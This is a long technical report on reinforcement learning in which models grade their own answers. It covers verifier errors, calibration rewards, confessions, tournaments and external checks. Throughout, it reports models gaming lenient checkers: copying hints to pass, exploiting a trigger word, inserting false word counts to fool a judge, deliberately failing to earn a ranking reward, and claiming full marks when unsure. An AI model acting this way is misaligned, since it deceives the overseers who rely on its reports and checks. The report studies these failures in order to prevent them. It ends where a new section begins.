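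They tested this with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, on the task of replacing a sequence of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right but the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was enough to pass. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but would pass, and 40% would fail. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

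The training record couldn't have shown that some accepted answers were wrong. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, the answers, rewards and updates are identical, so no analysis of them can distinguish the cases. The same argument applies to a self-graded loop if its record contains only the model's answers and grades.

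Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers, checking whether each is really correct. They then adjust the training updates to make the errors they find less likely, leaving out any part of the adjustment that would slow the growth in acceptance. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's test answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a quarter of the accepted answers. The errors in this task had an obvious common source, the hint, so a few audits probably taught the model more than they would have if its errors had been varied.

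Not all verifier errors grow during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) graded models' programs with software tests that were too lenient but still passed correct programs more readily than wrong ones. Wrong programs that passed did not become more common in any of the three model families.

Gupta and Joshi argue that the most important property of a checker's error is whether a model can learn to trigger it. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. If a checker consistently accepts one kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to give that answer routinely, but random errors give it no pattern to learn.

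### Confident wrong answers without a verifier

Without a verifier, training may reward a mistake simply because the model makes it every time. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for models that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Repeated attempts can reach the same wrong answer because the model is biased or because the search returns misleading text. A reward based on agreement between attempts then makes the model more likely to give that answer.

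To counter this, they group answers that mean the same thing and weight each group by both its size and its support in the retrieved documents. If m is a group's share of the attempts and r is its evidence score, its weight is proportional to m · exp(η · r), where η controls the influence of the evidence. A smaller group outweighs a larger one only if

difference in evidence scores > (1/η) · ln(larger share / smaller share)

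Hu and colleagues used four attempts per question and set η to 1. When three attempts agree on a wrong answer and the fourth is correct, the correct answer can win only if the evidence scores differ by more than ln 3, or about 1.10. This is impossible because each score lies between 0 and 1. At these settings, the method can therefore correct a narrow wrong majority but not a three-to-one majority.

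The measured benefit was also modest. With Qwen3-4B, the full method answered an average of 36.0% of questions exactly right across seven tests. Without the evidence weighting it reached 34.7%, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning method trained with the true answers reached 37.1%.

### Conditions and safeguards

The loop improves a model only if the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones among the answers the model currently writes. Improvement stalls if the grader accepts both equally often, if no answers pass, or if all attempts at a question receive the same reward. The model gets worse if the grader accepts wrong answers more often, or if training concentrates on an error that reliably passes. Because acceptance rates differ between questions, a model can improve on some questions while getting worse on others.

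*Early stopping* means ending training when accuracy on a set of questions with known answers stops rising. Shafayat and colleagues found that 1% of the DAPO problems, fewer than 200, was enough to stop training close to peak accuracy on all their tests. However, Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lin and colleagues in which average accuracy stayed flat or rose during training on majority answers, even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Developers therefore need to compare results question by question.

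Audits can correct the training as well as end it, but their effect depends on which problems they cover and how often they happen. According to Gupta and Joshi, *When Self-Belief Misleads* prevented collapse by obtaining true answers to a deliberately chosen 20% of the problems, but a random 20% did not prevent it. Egashira and colleagues needed a trusted checker at every second training step to prevent collapse.

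Keeping the grader fixed has had mixed results. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model choose a majority answer to each problem before training, then used those answers as labels throughout. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a fixed copy of a model scored new answers by self-certainty, and the model being trained exploited this scorer after about 100 steps. A scorer that changed along with the model still worked at 150 steps, although similar scorers failed in longer runs elsewhere.

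The two kinds of fixed grader, stored labels and fixed scorers, restrict training differently. Stored labels reward only one answer per problem, chosen in advance, so a model that gives the same answer to every problem earns little. However, a wrong label stays wrong throughout training. A fixed scorer rates whatever the model writes, so the model can learn to produce new text that the scorer rates too highly.

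Easier questions can also delay collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO problems that were easiest for the original model, and accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data. They also succeeded by choosing the problems on which the model's answers agreed most often, which required no known answers. But this method would also keep any problem on which the model consistently makes the same mistake.

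Most of this evidence comes from a narrow group of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters.

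## Training a model to grade itself truthfully

The loops in the previous section trained a model on its own grades, and any change in its grading was a side effect. A developer can also train the grading directly, by rewarding self-scores that match a better judgement of the answer. The fullest account concerns DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025. Shao and colleagues started from the finding that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one output tended to claim success, even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model could use the verifier's criticism to improve a proof, but it did not produce such criticism of its own work.

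### The verifier and the meta-verifier

The verifier came first. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that required proofs, had an earlier DeepSeek model write the proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws, and gives one of these scores. In reinforcement learning it earned

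1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward depends only on the score the verifier gives. A verifier could invent a flaw in a bad proof, give the right low score and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore added a *meta-verifier*, a model that reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They trained it on analyses that mathematicians had rated, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, so part of the rise may reflect analyses that suit this meta-verifier.

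Meta-verification penalises invented flaws but not missed ones. The meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Missed flaws are the more serious problem for selection because they let wrong answers through, while an invented flaw usually only leads to the rejection of a good candidate. Only the comparison with the expert's score penalises missed flaws.

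Later in training, the models also took over labelling from the experts. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and a majority vote over repeated meta-verifications decided whether each reported flaw was real. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no reported flaw was confirmed. Unclear cases were sent to experts or dropped from the data set. This process supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and in quality checks the labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof enters the data as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

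### The reward for a proof and its self-assessment

Shao and colleagues then trained the generator to write a proof followed by a critique and a self-score, in the same format as the verifier's analyses. The verifier scored the proof and rated the critique. For correctly formatted output,

reward = 0.76 · proof score + 0.24 · self-assessment score

self-assessment score = (1 − |self-score − proof score|) · critique rating

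If the critique gets the full rating of 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-score 0 | Self-score 0.5 | Self-score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

A wrong proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the model honestly scores it 0, and nothing if the model scores it 1. A correct proof that the model scores 1 earns 1. Writing a bad proof on purpose and admitting it earns at most 0.24, less than the minimum of 0.76 that a correct proof earns whatever its self-score.

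"Correct" here means that the verifier accepts the proof, so the generator is rewarded for agreeing with the verifier even when the verifier is wrong. If the generator finds a fatal gap that the verifier misses, reporting the gap and scoring the proof 0 gives a reward of 0.76, while omitting the gap and claiming full marks gives a reward of 1.

The formula also favours optimism when the model is unsure. Suppose the verifier will give a proof 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and let m be the average rating of the model's critique when it scores a bad proof 0. A self-score of 1 earns an average of 0.24 · p from the second term, and a self-score of 0 earns 0.24 · (1 − p) · m. Claiming full marks therefore pays more whenever

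p > m / (1 + m)

The threshold is 50% if the model can always identify the real flaw in a bad proof (m = 1), and drops to 33% if its critiques get only half marks. A model that suspects an error but can't locate it does better by claiming success, and a self-score of 1 can be given to anything from a doubtful proof to a near-certain one.

### Selecting proofs by self-score

Shao and colleagues tested selection on 31 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem. In each attempt it could revise its proof up to seven times, stopping when it gave itself full marks. The researchers then kept the proof with the highest self-score, a measure they call Best@32. The selected proofs scored well above the average of the 32.

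The grader in this experiment was DeepSeek's own final verifier, which decided by majority vote over 32 analyses. The generator had started from the verifier's parameters, and training had rewarded it for predicting such a verifier's scores. The result therefore shows that the generator learned to predict the verifier's verdict, but it gives little information about errors that both miss.

A larger search provides better evidence because mathematicians graded the results. The final generator did all the writing and checking:

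1. It wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses in all.
2. It took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported flaws. From each pair it wrote a revised proof, which joined the pool.
3. It repeated the second step for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 analyses.

The mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proof of each problem:

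| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results were at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score was 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses. On the other problems, the model had usually found real flaws in its own proofs. Its self-assessments distinguished solved from unsolved problems fairly well, though on only 24 problems. Only one proof per problem was graded, so the results don't give a false-accept rate. Other systems may grade themselves less accurately. The NVIDIA system described in the first section gave itself too much credit on two of the six problems at the 2026 IMO.

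### Proper scoring rules

DeepSeek's reward measures the distance between the self-score and the verifier's score, and this encourages a model to round its confidence up or down. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, and correctness counts as 1 or 0. The average errors for three possible statements of confidence are:

| Stated confidence | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
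|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives the best expected result when the model states the true probability. Squared error, known as the *Brier score*, is a proper scoring rule. Absolute error isn't, because its expected value is lowest when the model claims certainty.

A proper scoring rule alone makes a poor reward, since a model can earn a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports that the small model Qwen 2.5 3B, when trained on the Brier score alone, was no more than 0.03% accurate on any test.

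Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a reward for correctness. With a = 1 for a correct answer, a = 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence,

reward = a − (q − a)²

If the answer is correct with probability p and the model states q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its confidence accurately.

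Doubling the Brier penalty changes the expected reward to 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half. On such questions the model earns more by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which earns exactly 0. The study of reward functions tested this on questions about a set of documents, some of which the researchers had removed. Training on correctness alone gave 62.7% accuracy on easy questions and 21.0% on hard ones. The ordinary penalty gave similar figures of 63.2% and 20.3%, while the doubled penalty lowered them to 53.0% and 9.6%. With the doubled penalty, accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems and fell almost to zero on another. The formula can therefore show when answering "Unknown" earns more, but it cannot predict whether a model will learn to do so in a particular training run.

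*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over acceptance thresholds. Suppose the software picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and shows the answer only if the stated confidence q is at least t. A correct answer earns 2(1 − t) if shown, a wrong one loses 2t if shown, and a hidden answer earns nothing. The average over all thresholds is 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the formula above. Training with this reward prepares the self-score for any threshold a developer might choose later. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

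Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Their method produced a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%), and the area under the ROC curve was higher (0.69 compared with 0.50). On six tests unlike the training questions, the calibration error was 0.21 compared with 0.46, so confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

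Better calibration did not always mean the best ranking of answers. After training on mathematics, the combined method had an area under the curve of 0.67, while a separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were correct, reached 0.78. The combined method matched the classifier only after preliminary training on 500 examples in which a stronger model had written the analysis of uncertainty, and this preliminary training lowered accuracy on other subjects.

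### Separating the two rewards

Another way to stop a model from failing on purpose is to use the reward for the score to train only the score, not the answer. Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, ADPO, for models that answer questions about images (*Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*). They first tried a simple reward for scoring correct answers high and wrong answers low. More than 80% of the answers earning this reward were correct, so the model learned to score everything high, and within 17 training steps nearly all its self-scores had converged to 1.

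ADPO instead rewards the order of the scores. If six of eight answers to a question are correct, the reward for a wrong answer's self-score is the fraction of those six that scored higher. Ties add nothing to the reward, so the model no longer benefits from giving every answer a 1. This reward suits best-of-N better than it suits threshold acceptance, because it makes scores comparable only between answers to the same question.

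Adding the ranking reward to the answer reward led the model to give obviously wrong answers with low self-scores. Such answers can earn more reward than honest attempts. Suppose an honest attempt has a 30% chance of being correct and earns an average of 0.6 for its ranking, for an average total of 0.9. A deliberately wrong answer with the lowest score earns 0 for the answer and 1 for its ranking, provided that some other candidates are correct.

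Qiu and colleagues therefore calculated the two rewards separately and applied them to different tokens. The answer reward trains only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the ranking reward trains only the self-score tokens, so a wrong answer gets no reward from the low self-score that follows it. Both rewards still update the same model parameters.

On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, a single answer from the ADPO model was correct 62.4% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Choosing the answer it scored highest out of eight raised the ADPO model's accuracy to 65.0%, while majority voting with the ordinary model reached 62.9%. The improved grading did not transfer to the ordinary model's answers on this test. When the ADPO model selected among them, accuracy was 60.5%, slightly below the 60.8% the ordinary model achieved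 by selecting among its own. The grading did transfer on a phone-operation test, where using the ADPO model as judge raised the untrained model's success rate from 54.3% to 64.7%.

OpenAI's *confessions* separate the rewards more completely by putting the self-report in its own output. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model first answers a request, then writes a report stating what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting a failure does not reduce the reward for the original answer.

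Barak and colleagues argue that a model can earn more reward by confessing honestly than by lying, even if the judge of the confession is as easy to fool as the judge of the answer. This is because confessing honestly is easier than solving a hard task. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so trying to trick the tests earns more on average. Even if a false confession also succeeds half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge confirms it more than half the time. The judge can usually confirm an admitted fault easily, because the model can point to it.

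One of their experiments deliberately used a weak judge. The task required sentences of particular lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The same weak model judged the confessions, but they still became more accurate during training. After confession training, the model was also more likely to admit bad behaviour in tests unlike those it had trained on, although results varied between tests.

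Confessions are less reliable for mistakes caused by confusion than for deliberate rule-breaking, which limits their use for selecting answers. A model that inserts a false word count has evidence of what it did, but a model that miscalculates 17 × 4 as 78 has no such evidence to report. A confession also reveals failures only on the objectives it covers.

### Training on error detection

These rewards assume that a model can learn to recognise its mistakes in the course of learning to solve problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested the two skills separately. They trained some models only to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were correct, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in each batch. All the models then judged solutions written by a DeepSeek model,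 with the following accuracy:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on solving problems gave the two smaller models little or no improvement in checking. But training on checking improved solving about as much as training on solving did. Across six tests, the 7B model solved 38.4% of problems after training only on checking and 38.9% after training only on solving, and it used about a quarter as many tokens after training on checking. It solved 40.3% after training that alternated between the two.

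The benefit for selection was smaller. Chen and colleagues trained the smallest model to check answers, then combined its self-verification with majority voting. Accuracy rose by 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points on two tests, did not change on a third, and rose by 3.4 points on the fourth, AIME 2025, where 3.4 points amounts to one problem out of 30.

*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer and grade together, and adjusted the grading reward to prevent the model from accepting every answer. Suppose six of eight answers to a problem are correct. Accepting a correct answer earns 0.5, rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5, and a mistake earns nothing. Accepting all eight or rejecting all eight then earns 3, while grading all eight correctly earns 6.

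The trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B judged its own MATH-500 solutions correctly 87.2% of the time, up from 73.2% for the untrained model. Accepting every solution would have scored nearly as well, since the trained model's own accuracy was 83.6%. With 16 samples per problem, weighting votes by self-score beat ordinary voting on four of five tests. Weighting raised accuracy from 86.0% to 87.2% on MATH-500 but lowered it from 21.7% to 19.0% on AIME 2025.

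A label of "correct" or "wrong" also doesn't show where the error is. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) supplies that information with a reference solution. Two copies of the model are given the problem and an attempted solution, but only one copy, the teacher, is also given the reference. As the other copy, the student, writes its critique, training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. A second reward trains the student to reach the right verdict. The teacher's task is easier because it can compare the attempt with the reference, and the student learns to produce similar criticism without the reference.

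Wu and Raghunathan tested this on problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time. The verifier criticised each solution and the unchanged generator revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On hard mathematics problems, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. The difference was larger in science. On problems that the generator had never solved in preliminary tests, accuracy was 21.0% with the trained verifier and 2.1% with the untrained one. With the untrained verifier, scores kept rising each round while accuracy stayed nearly flat. The trained verifier also improved best-of-N selection for all three generators tested.

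They also added a meta-verifier's ratings to the verifier's reward, using GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's expert-trained model, and found little effect. GPT-5.2 may have been a poor substitute. But DeepSeek's rules for meta-verification would also have helped little with this task, because they don't penalise a verifier for missing flaws, which is the mistake a reference solution helps a model avoid.

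### What selection does to honest scores

All these methods try to make a model's self-scores accurate on the outputs it produces in training. During training, the model can earn a reward for accurately giving an answer a low score. Selection discards that answer but keeps any wrong answers that the model still scores high.

Suppose a model trained with DeepSeek's reward gives 98% of its wrong proofs a score of 0 and the other 2% a score of 1. If its critiques receive full ratings, its wrong proofs earn an average reward of 0.235 out of a possible 0.24, so training has almost nothing left to correct. But if the model is correct in only one of every hundred attempts at a hard problem and accepts 90% of its correct proofs, the accepted-answer formula shows that 69% of the proofs it accepts are still wrong.

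Calibration that holds only on average over many questions doesn't prevent this either. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, 94% of accepted answers were correct with one draw per question, so a self-score of 0.94 for each would have been well calibrated. With 50 draws per question, each accepted answer would still have scored 0.94, but only 58% of them were correct.

The results of Damani and colleagues fit this account. When their calibrated model answered questions several times, keeping the answer with the highest confidence (best-of-N) worked less well than a confidence-weighted vote. On subjects outside its training, the model also gave mutually exclusive answers high confidences that added up to more than 100%. Best-of-N selects a single overconfident mistake, but in a weighted vote several moderately confident correct answers can outweigh it.

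## Checks that do not rest on the model's own score

A confidence-weighted vote still relies on the model's own score. Developers can go further and replace that score, partly or completely. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how far they depart from a model grading its own answers one at a time:

| Check | Errors it removes | Errors it keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model compares answers in pairs | Ties and shifts in the grading scale | Beliefs that make a wrong answer look right | One call per comparison |
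| Majority vote | Grading errors of every kind | The model's most common mistakes | Nothing beyond drawing the answers, but they have to match |
| Grader from another model family | Blind spots of one model | Mistakes that both models make | A second model |
| Search for specific errors, each checked separately | Flaws the model can recognise once it has located them | Flaws it never locates | Many calls per solution |
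| Outside evidence on single claims | Errors in the claims checked | Errors in everything else | Collecting the evidence |
| Software tests | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Wrong results on other inputs | Writing good tests |
| Formal proof | Invalid reasoning | A wrong translation of the question | Translating the question and the proof |

### Tournaments between a model's own answers

The ties between separate grades can be extreme. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, show a case in which 15 of 16 candidates got 10 out of 10. Their alternative is a tournament in which the same model compares the candidates two at a time:

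1. Pair the candidates at random. For each pair, the model reads both answers and rates both from 1 to 10 in a single call.
2. Give every candidate at least two opponents, pairing those with few comparisons against others of similar standing.
3. Sort the candidates by standing and compare close neighbours that have not yet met. Repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest standing.

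A candidate's standing is the share of its comparisons it won, weighted toward those where the two ratings were far apart. If the weight were simply the gap between the ratings, a candidate that won one comparison 9 to 3 and lost another 5 to 6 would have a standing of 6/7, or 86%. An unweighted count would give it 50%. The third step follows the Swiss system used in chess tournaments and uses most of the budget on candidates that are hard to separate. Comparing every pair of 16 candidates takes 120 calls, while Singh and colleagues used between 16 and 48.

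The baseline graded each candidate separately on the same 1-to-10 scale, with 16 candidates per problem. On CodeContests, a programming test, the tournament raised the accuracy of the selected answers from 66.1% to 73.3%. The largest gain in mathematics was 10 percentage points, for the open model GPT-OSS-20B on problems from HMMT, a contest for school students. Extra computation doesn't explain the advantage, because with a budget of 64 calls for each method, Qwen3-4B averaged 33% on programming tests with separate grades and 45% with comparisons.

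The gains were smaller on a more realistic task. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 reported software bugs, then chose among them after reading only the bug report and the patches. The first patch fixed the bug 26.3% of the time, the patch with the highest grade when each was graded separately did so 28.3% of the time, and the tournament winner did so 33.3% of the time.

Rating two answers in one call keeps shifts in scale between calls from affecting the comparison, because lenient scoring raises both ratings. It can also help the model detect an error by showing it the line where the answers disagree. But a model that consistently computes 17 × 4 as 78 will prefer 418 to 408 in every round. A high rank in the tournament shows only that an answer beat the others, so this method suits best-of-N but is of little use for threshold acceptance.

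Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to write and compare programs at the same time, using software tests to check which were correct. The model learned two shortcuts. It rated every program close to the middle of the scale, which limited its error, so the researchers rewarded only ratings within 0.2 of the correct value on a scale from 0 to 1. It also drifted towards writing empty programs, because a pair of bad programs is easy to judge. To prevent this, they left out pairs without a correct program. With both fixes, the model scored 6.5 to 7.3 points higher on three tests than one trained to grade programs separately.

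### Votes and graders from other models

Majority voting needs no grader, so a polished style or a confident critique can't sway the result. With enough draws, it returns whichever answer the model gives most often. If the most common answer is wrong and has a 35% share, while the correct answer has 30%, drawing more candidates makes the vote more likely to return the wrong answer.

Voting also needs answers that software can match, so Singh and colleagues count code, software agents and open-ended questions among the cases where it works badly. Voting on conclusions can't identify a valid proof either, because every candidate ends with the statement to be proved. A developer could have a model group essays or plans by meaning and then count the answers in each group, but the result would again depend on the model's judgement, here about which answers are equivalent.

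A grader from another model family can judge any kind of answer. In the studies described earlier, stronger outside graders usually helped and weaker ones sometimes did harm. The benefit of a second grader depends on how often it accepts the wrong answers that passed the first. On the hard question from the section on grading errors, only 13.6% of the answers that passed one grader were correct. If a second grader accepts 90% of those correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the correct share rises to 32%. If the two models make many of the same mistakes and the second accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the share reaches only 19%. A developer can't predict this benefit from the second grader's accuracy on ordinary answers, because the wrong answers that pass the first grader aren't typical.

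### Naming an error before judging it

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) address a situation common in research, where valid solutions are rare, no automatic check exists, and an expert has to read whatever the grader passes. Losing a valid solution is a serious error, so they first cap the share of valid solutions the grader may reject, typically at 5%, and then try to reject as many invalid solutions as possible within that limit. In this report's terms, they hold the true-accept rate (TAR) at 95% or more and lower the false-accept rate (FAR).

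Their method, OSVERIFY, rests on the idea that checking whether a particular step is wrong is easier than finding the wrong step. It works as follows:

1. The model splits the solution into two parts and, if they are long enough, splits each part again.
2. It reads the whole solution and each part in turn, and lists specific errors. Each entry identifies a step and explains how the error would invalidate the solution. The full problem and solution stay in the prompt throughout.
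3. In separate calls, a model judges each proposed error 16 times as unreal, minor or substantial.
4. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes for any one error. The software rejects the solution if this share reaches a threshold.

DeepSeek's meta-verifier also checked whether reported flaws were real, but it was used mainly in training. OSVERIFY runs this check on every solution it screens. Its basic version uses an untrained model for both roles.

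Nie and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgement on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to research-level problems. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an area under the ROC curve of 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging named errors. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because people labelled the solutions as valid or invalid, while GPT-6 Astra determined which of the named errors were substantial. Two language models' judgements may match each other more often than either model's match a mathematician's.

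The effect on whole solutions is better evidence. With at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, OSVERIFY rejected 58.0% of the invalid ones on FirstProof-Eval, while sixteen votes on each whole solution rejected 35.9%. More votes on whole solutions did not close the gap. In a separate run, going from 16 votes to 64 left the share rejected at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval and lowered it from 41.4% to 39.7% on problems from the Putnam contest. But under the strictest limit, with no valid solution rejected, raising the number of votes on named errors from 10 to 30 increased the share of invalid solutions rejected from 38.7% to 56.5%.

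OSVERIFY uses a lot of tokens, roughly 187,000 per solution on one of the tests, but voting still did worse when both methods used the same number of tokens. At about 128,000 tokens per solution on the Putnam problems, voting rejected 41.4% of invalid solutions and OSVERIFY rejected 86.2%.

The check misses any flaw that the model doesn't propose, because a solution with no proposed errors scores zero and passes. This was already the main limit on Hard2Verify, a set of solutions that mathematicians had marked step by step. Training the judging step brought no further gain there, because the model had proposed no real flaw for that step to confirm in most of the invalid solutions that still passed.

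### What the expert still has to read

Turning the accepted-answer formula upside down gives the number of candidates an expert reads for each valid one. With p as the share of candidates that are valid,

candidates read per valid one = 1 + (1 − p) · FAR / (p · TAR)

If 5% of candidates are valid and the TAR is 95%, the fraction (1 − p) / (p · TAR) is 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95) = 20, so the expert reads 1 + 20 · FAR candidates for each valid one. Without a filter, the expert reads 20 for each valid one. A filter with a FAR of 30% reduces this to 7, and one with a FAR of 5% reduces it to 2.

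The next table applies this formula to the FARs that Nie and colleagues measured with gpt-oss-120b. "Trained" means that they had also trained the model that judges the proposed errors:

| Test | Voting on whole solutions | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 13.3 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Hard2Verify | 7.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| FirstProof-Eval | 13.8 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

These are projections. In the actual tests, between 19% and 46% of the solutions were valid. A pool with only 5% valid solutions would probably come from harder problems, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

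Nie and colleagues summarise the benefit as an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions for an expert to review, or 57% fewer with training, but both averages are for gpt-oss-120b. The same calculation for GPT-5 mini, the other model they tested, gives about 35%, mainly because voting already worked well for it on Hard2Verify.

They also chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they measured the results, which inflates every method's results. In a fairer test, they set the threshold for the Putnam problems using 100 other valid solutions. OSVERIFY then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting could not reject any invalid solutions without risking the rejection of too many valid ones.

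With stronger models in both roles, OSVERIFY found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. OpenAI's internal models had overlooked these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. A selector that rejected every paper with a real mistake would have rejected 11 results that were essentially right, so the method has to separate substantial errors from minor ones. OSVERIFY also found a mistake that human readers and twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed in a paper on a number theory conjecture.

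### Evidence about part of an answer

Sometimes nobody can check a whole answer, but part of it is easy to check. A description of a medical scan might name the type of scan, the part of the body and a diagnosis. The file's metadata can show whether the type of scan is right, even if nothing available can show whether the diagnosis is.

In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) choose among candidate answers using checks that do not rest on the model's own score. They break the answers into claims and record whether each candidate asserts a claim, denies it or leaves it open. One check can then count in favor of some candidates and against others. In the ideal case, where 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, checking the six claims identifies the correct candidate, whereas checking whole candidates one by one could take 63 checks.

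The procedure starts from the majority vote and spends a limited budget on the checks most likely to change the winner. Each kind of check has a reliability κ, which measures how well it separates correct candidates from incorrect ones. When a check supports a candidate, its score changes by

new odds = old odds × κ / (1 − κ)

and when a check contradicts the candidate, the odds are divided by the same factor. A κ of 0.5 changes nothing. A κ of 0.62, about the best that any structured check achieved, multiplies the odds by 1.6.

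Zhang and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidates per question. The gains over majority voting were between 0.26 and 0.58 percentage points, and for two of the four sets the 95% interval included zero. The gains were small partly because the evidence was weak. When a model examined the image to check a single claim, κ was between 0.50 and 0.54, so most checks barely changed the scores. The model that made these checks was also a larger version of the one that wrote the answers, so much of the evidence came from a related model.

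The other reason is that selection accuracy cannot exceed pass@N, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate. On the hardest set, voting chose a wrong answer to 1,333 of 2,000 questions, and for 706 of those none of the 16 candidates was correct.

### Tests that a computer can run

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so length, tone and familiar phrasing have no effect. It still accepts programs that fail only on untested inputs, like the earlier example that handled whole numbers but not decimals. If the model writes both the program and the tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both, and the faulty program then passes.

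Some mathematical problems also allow a direct check. If a conjecture claims that no object with certain properties exists, a program can often check whether a proposed counterexample has them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems limited to those whose solutions a computer can verify, so that nobody has to read a proof each time a model attempts one.

Most open problems don't have this form. OpenAI released results on 372 problems in October 2026, and only 78 (21%) were counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Most of the rest were general proofs, which have no single object for a program to test.

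### What a formal proof leaves open

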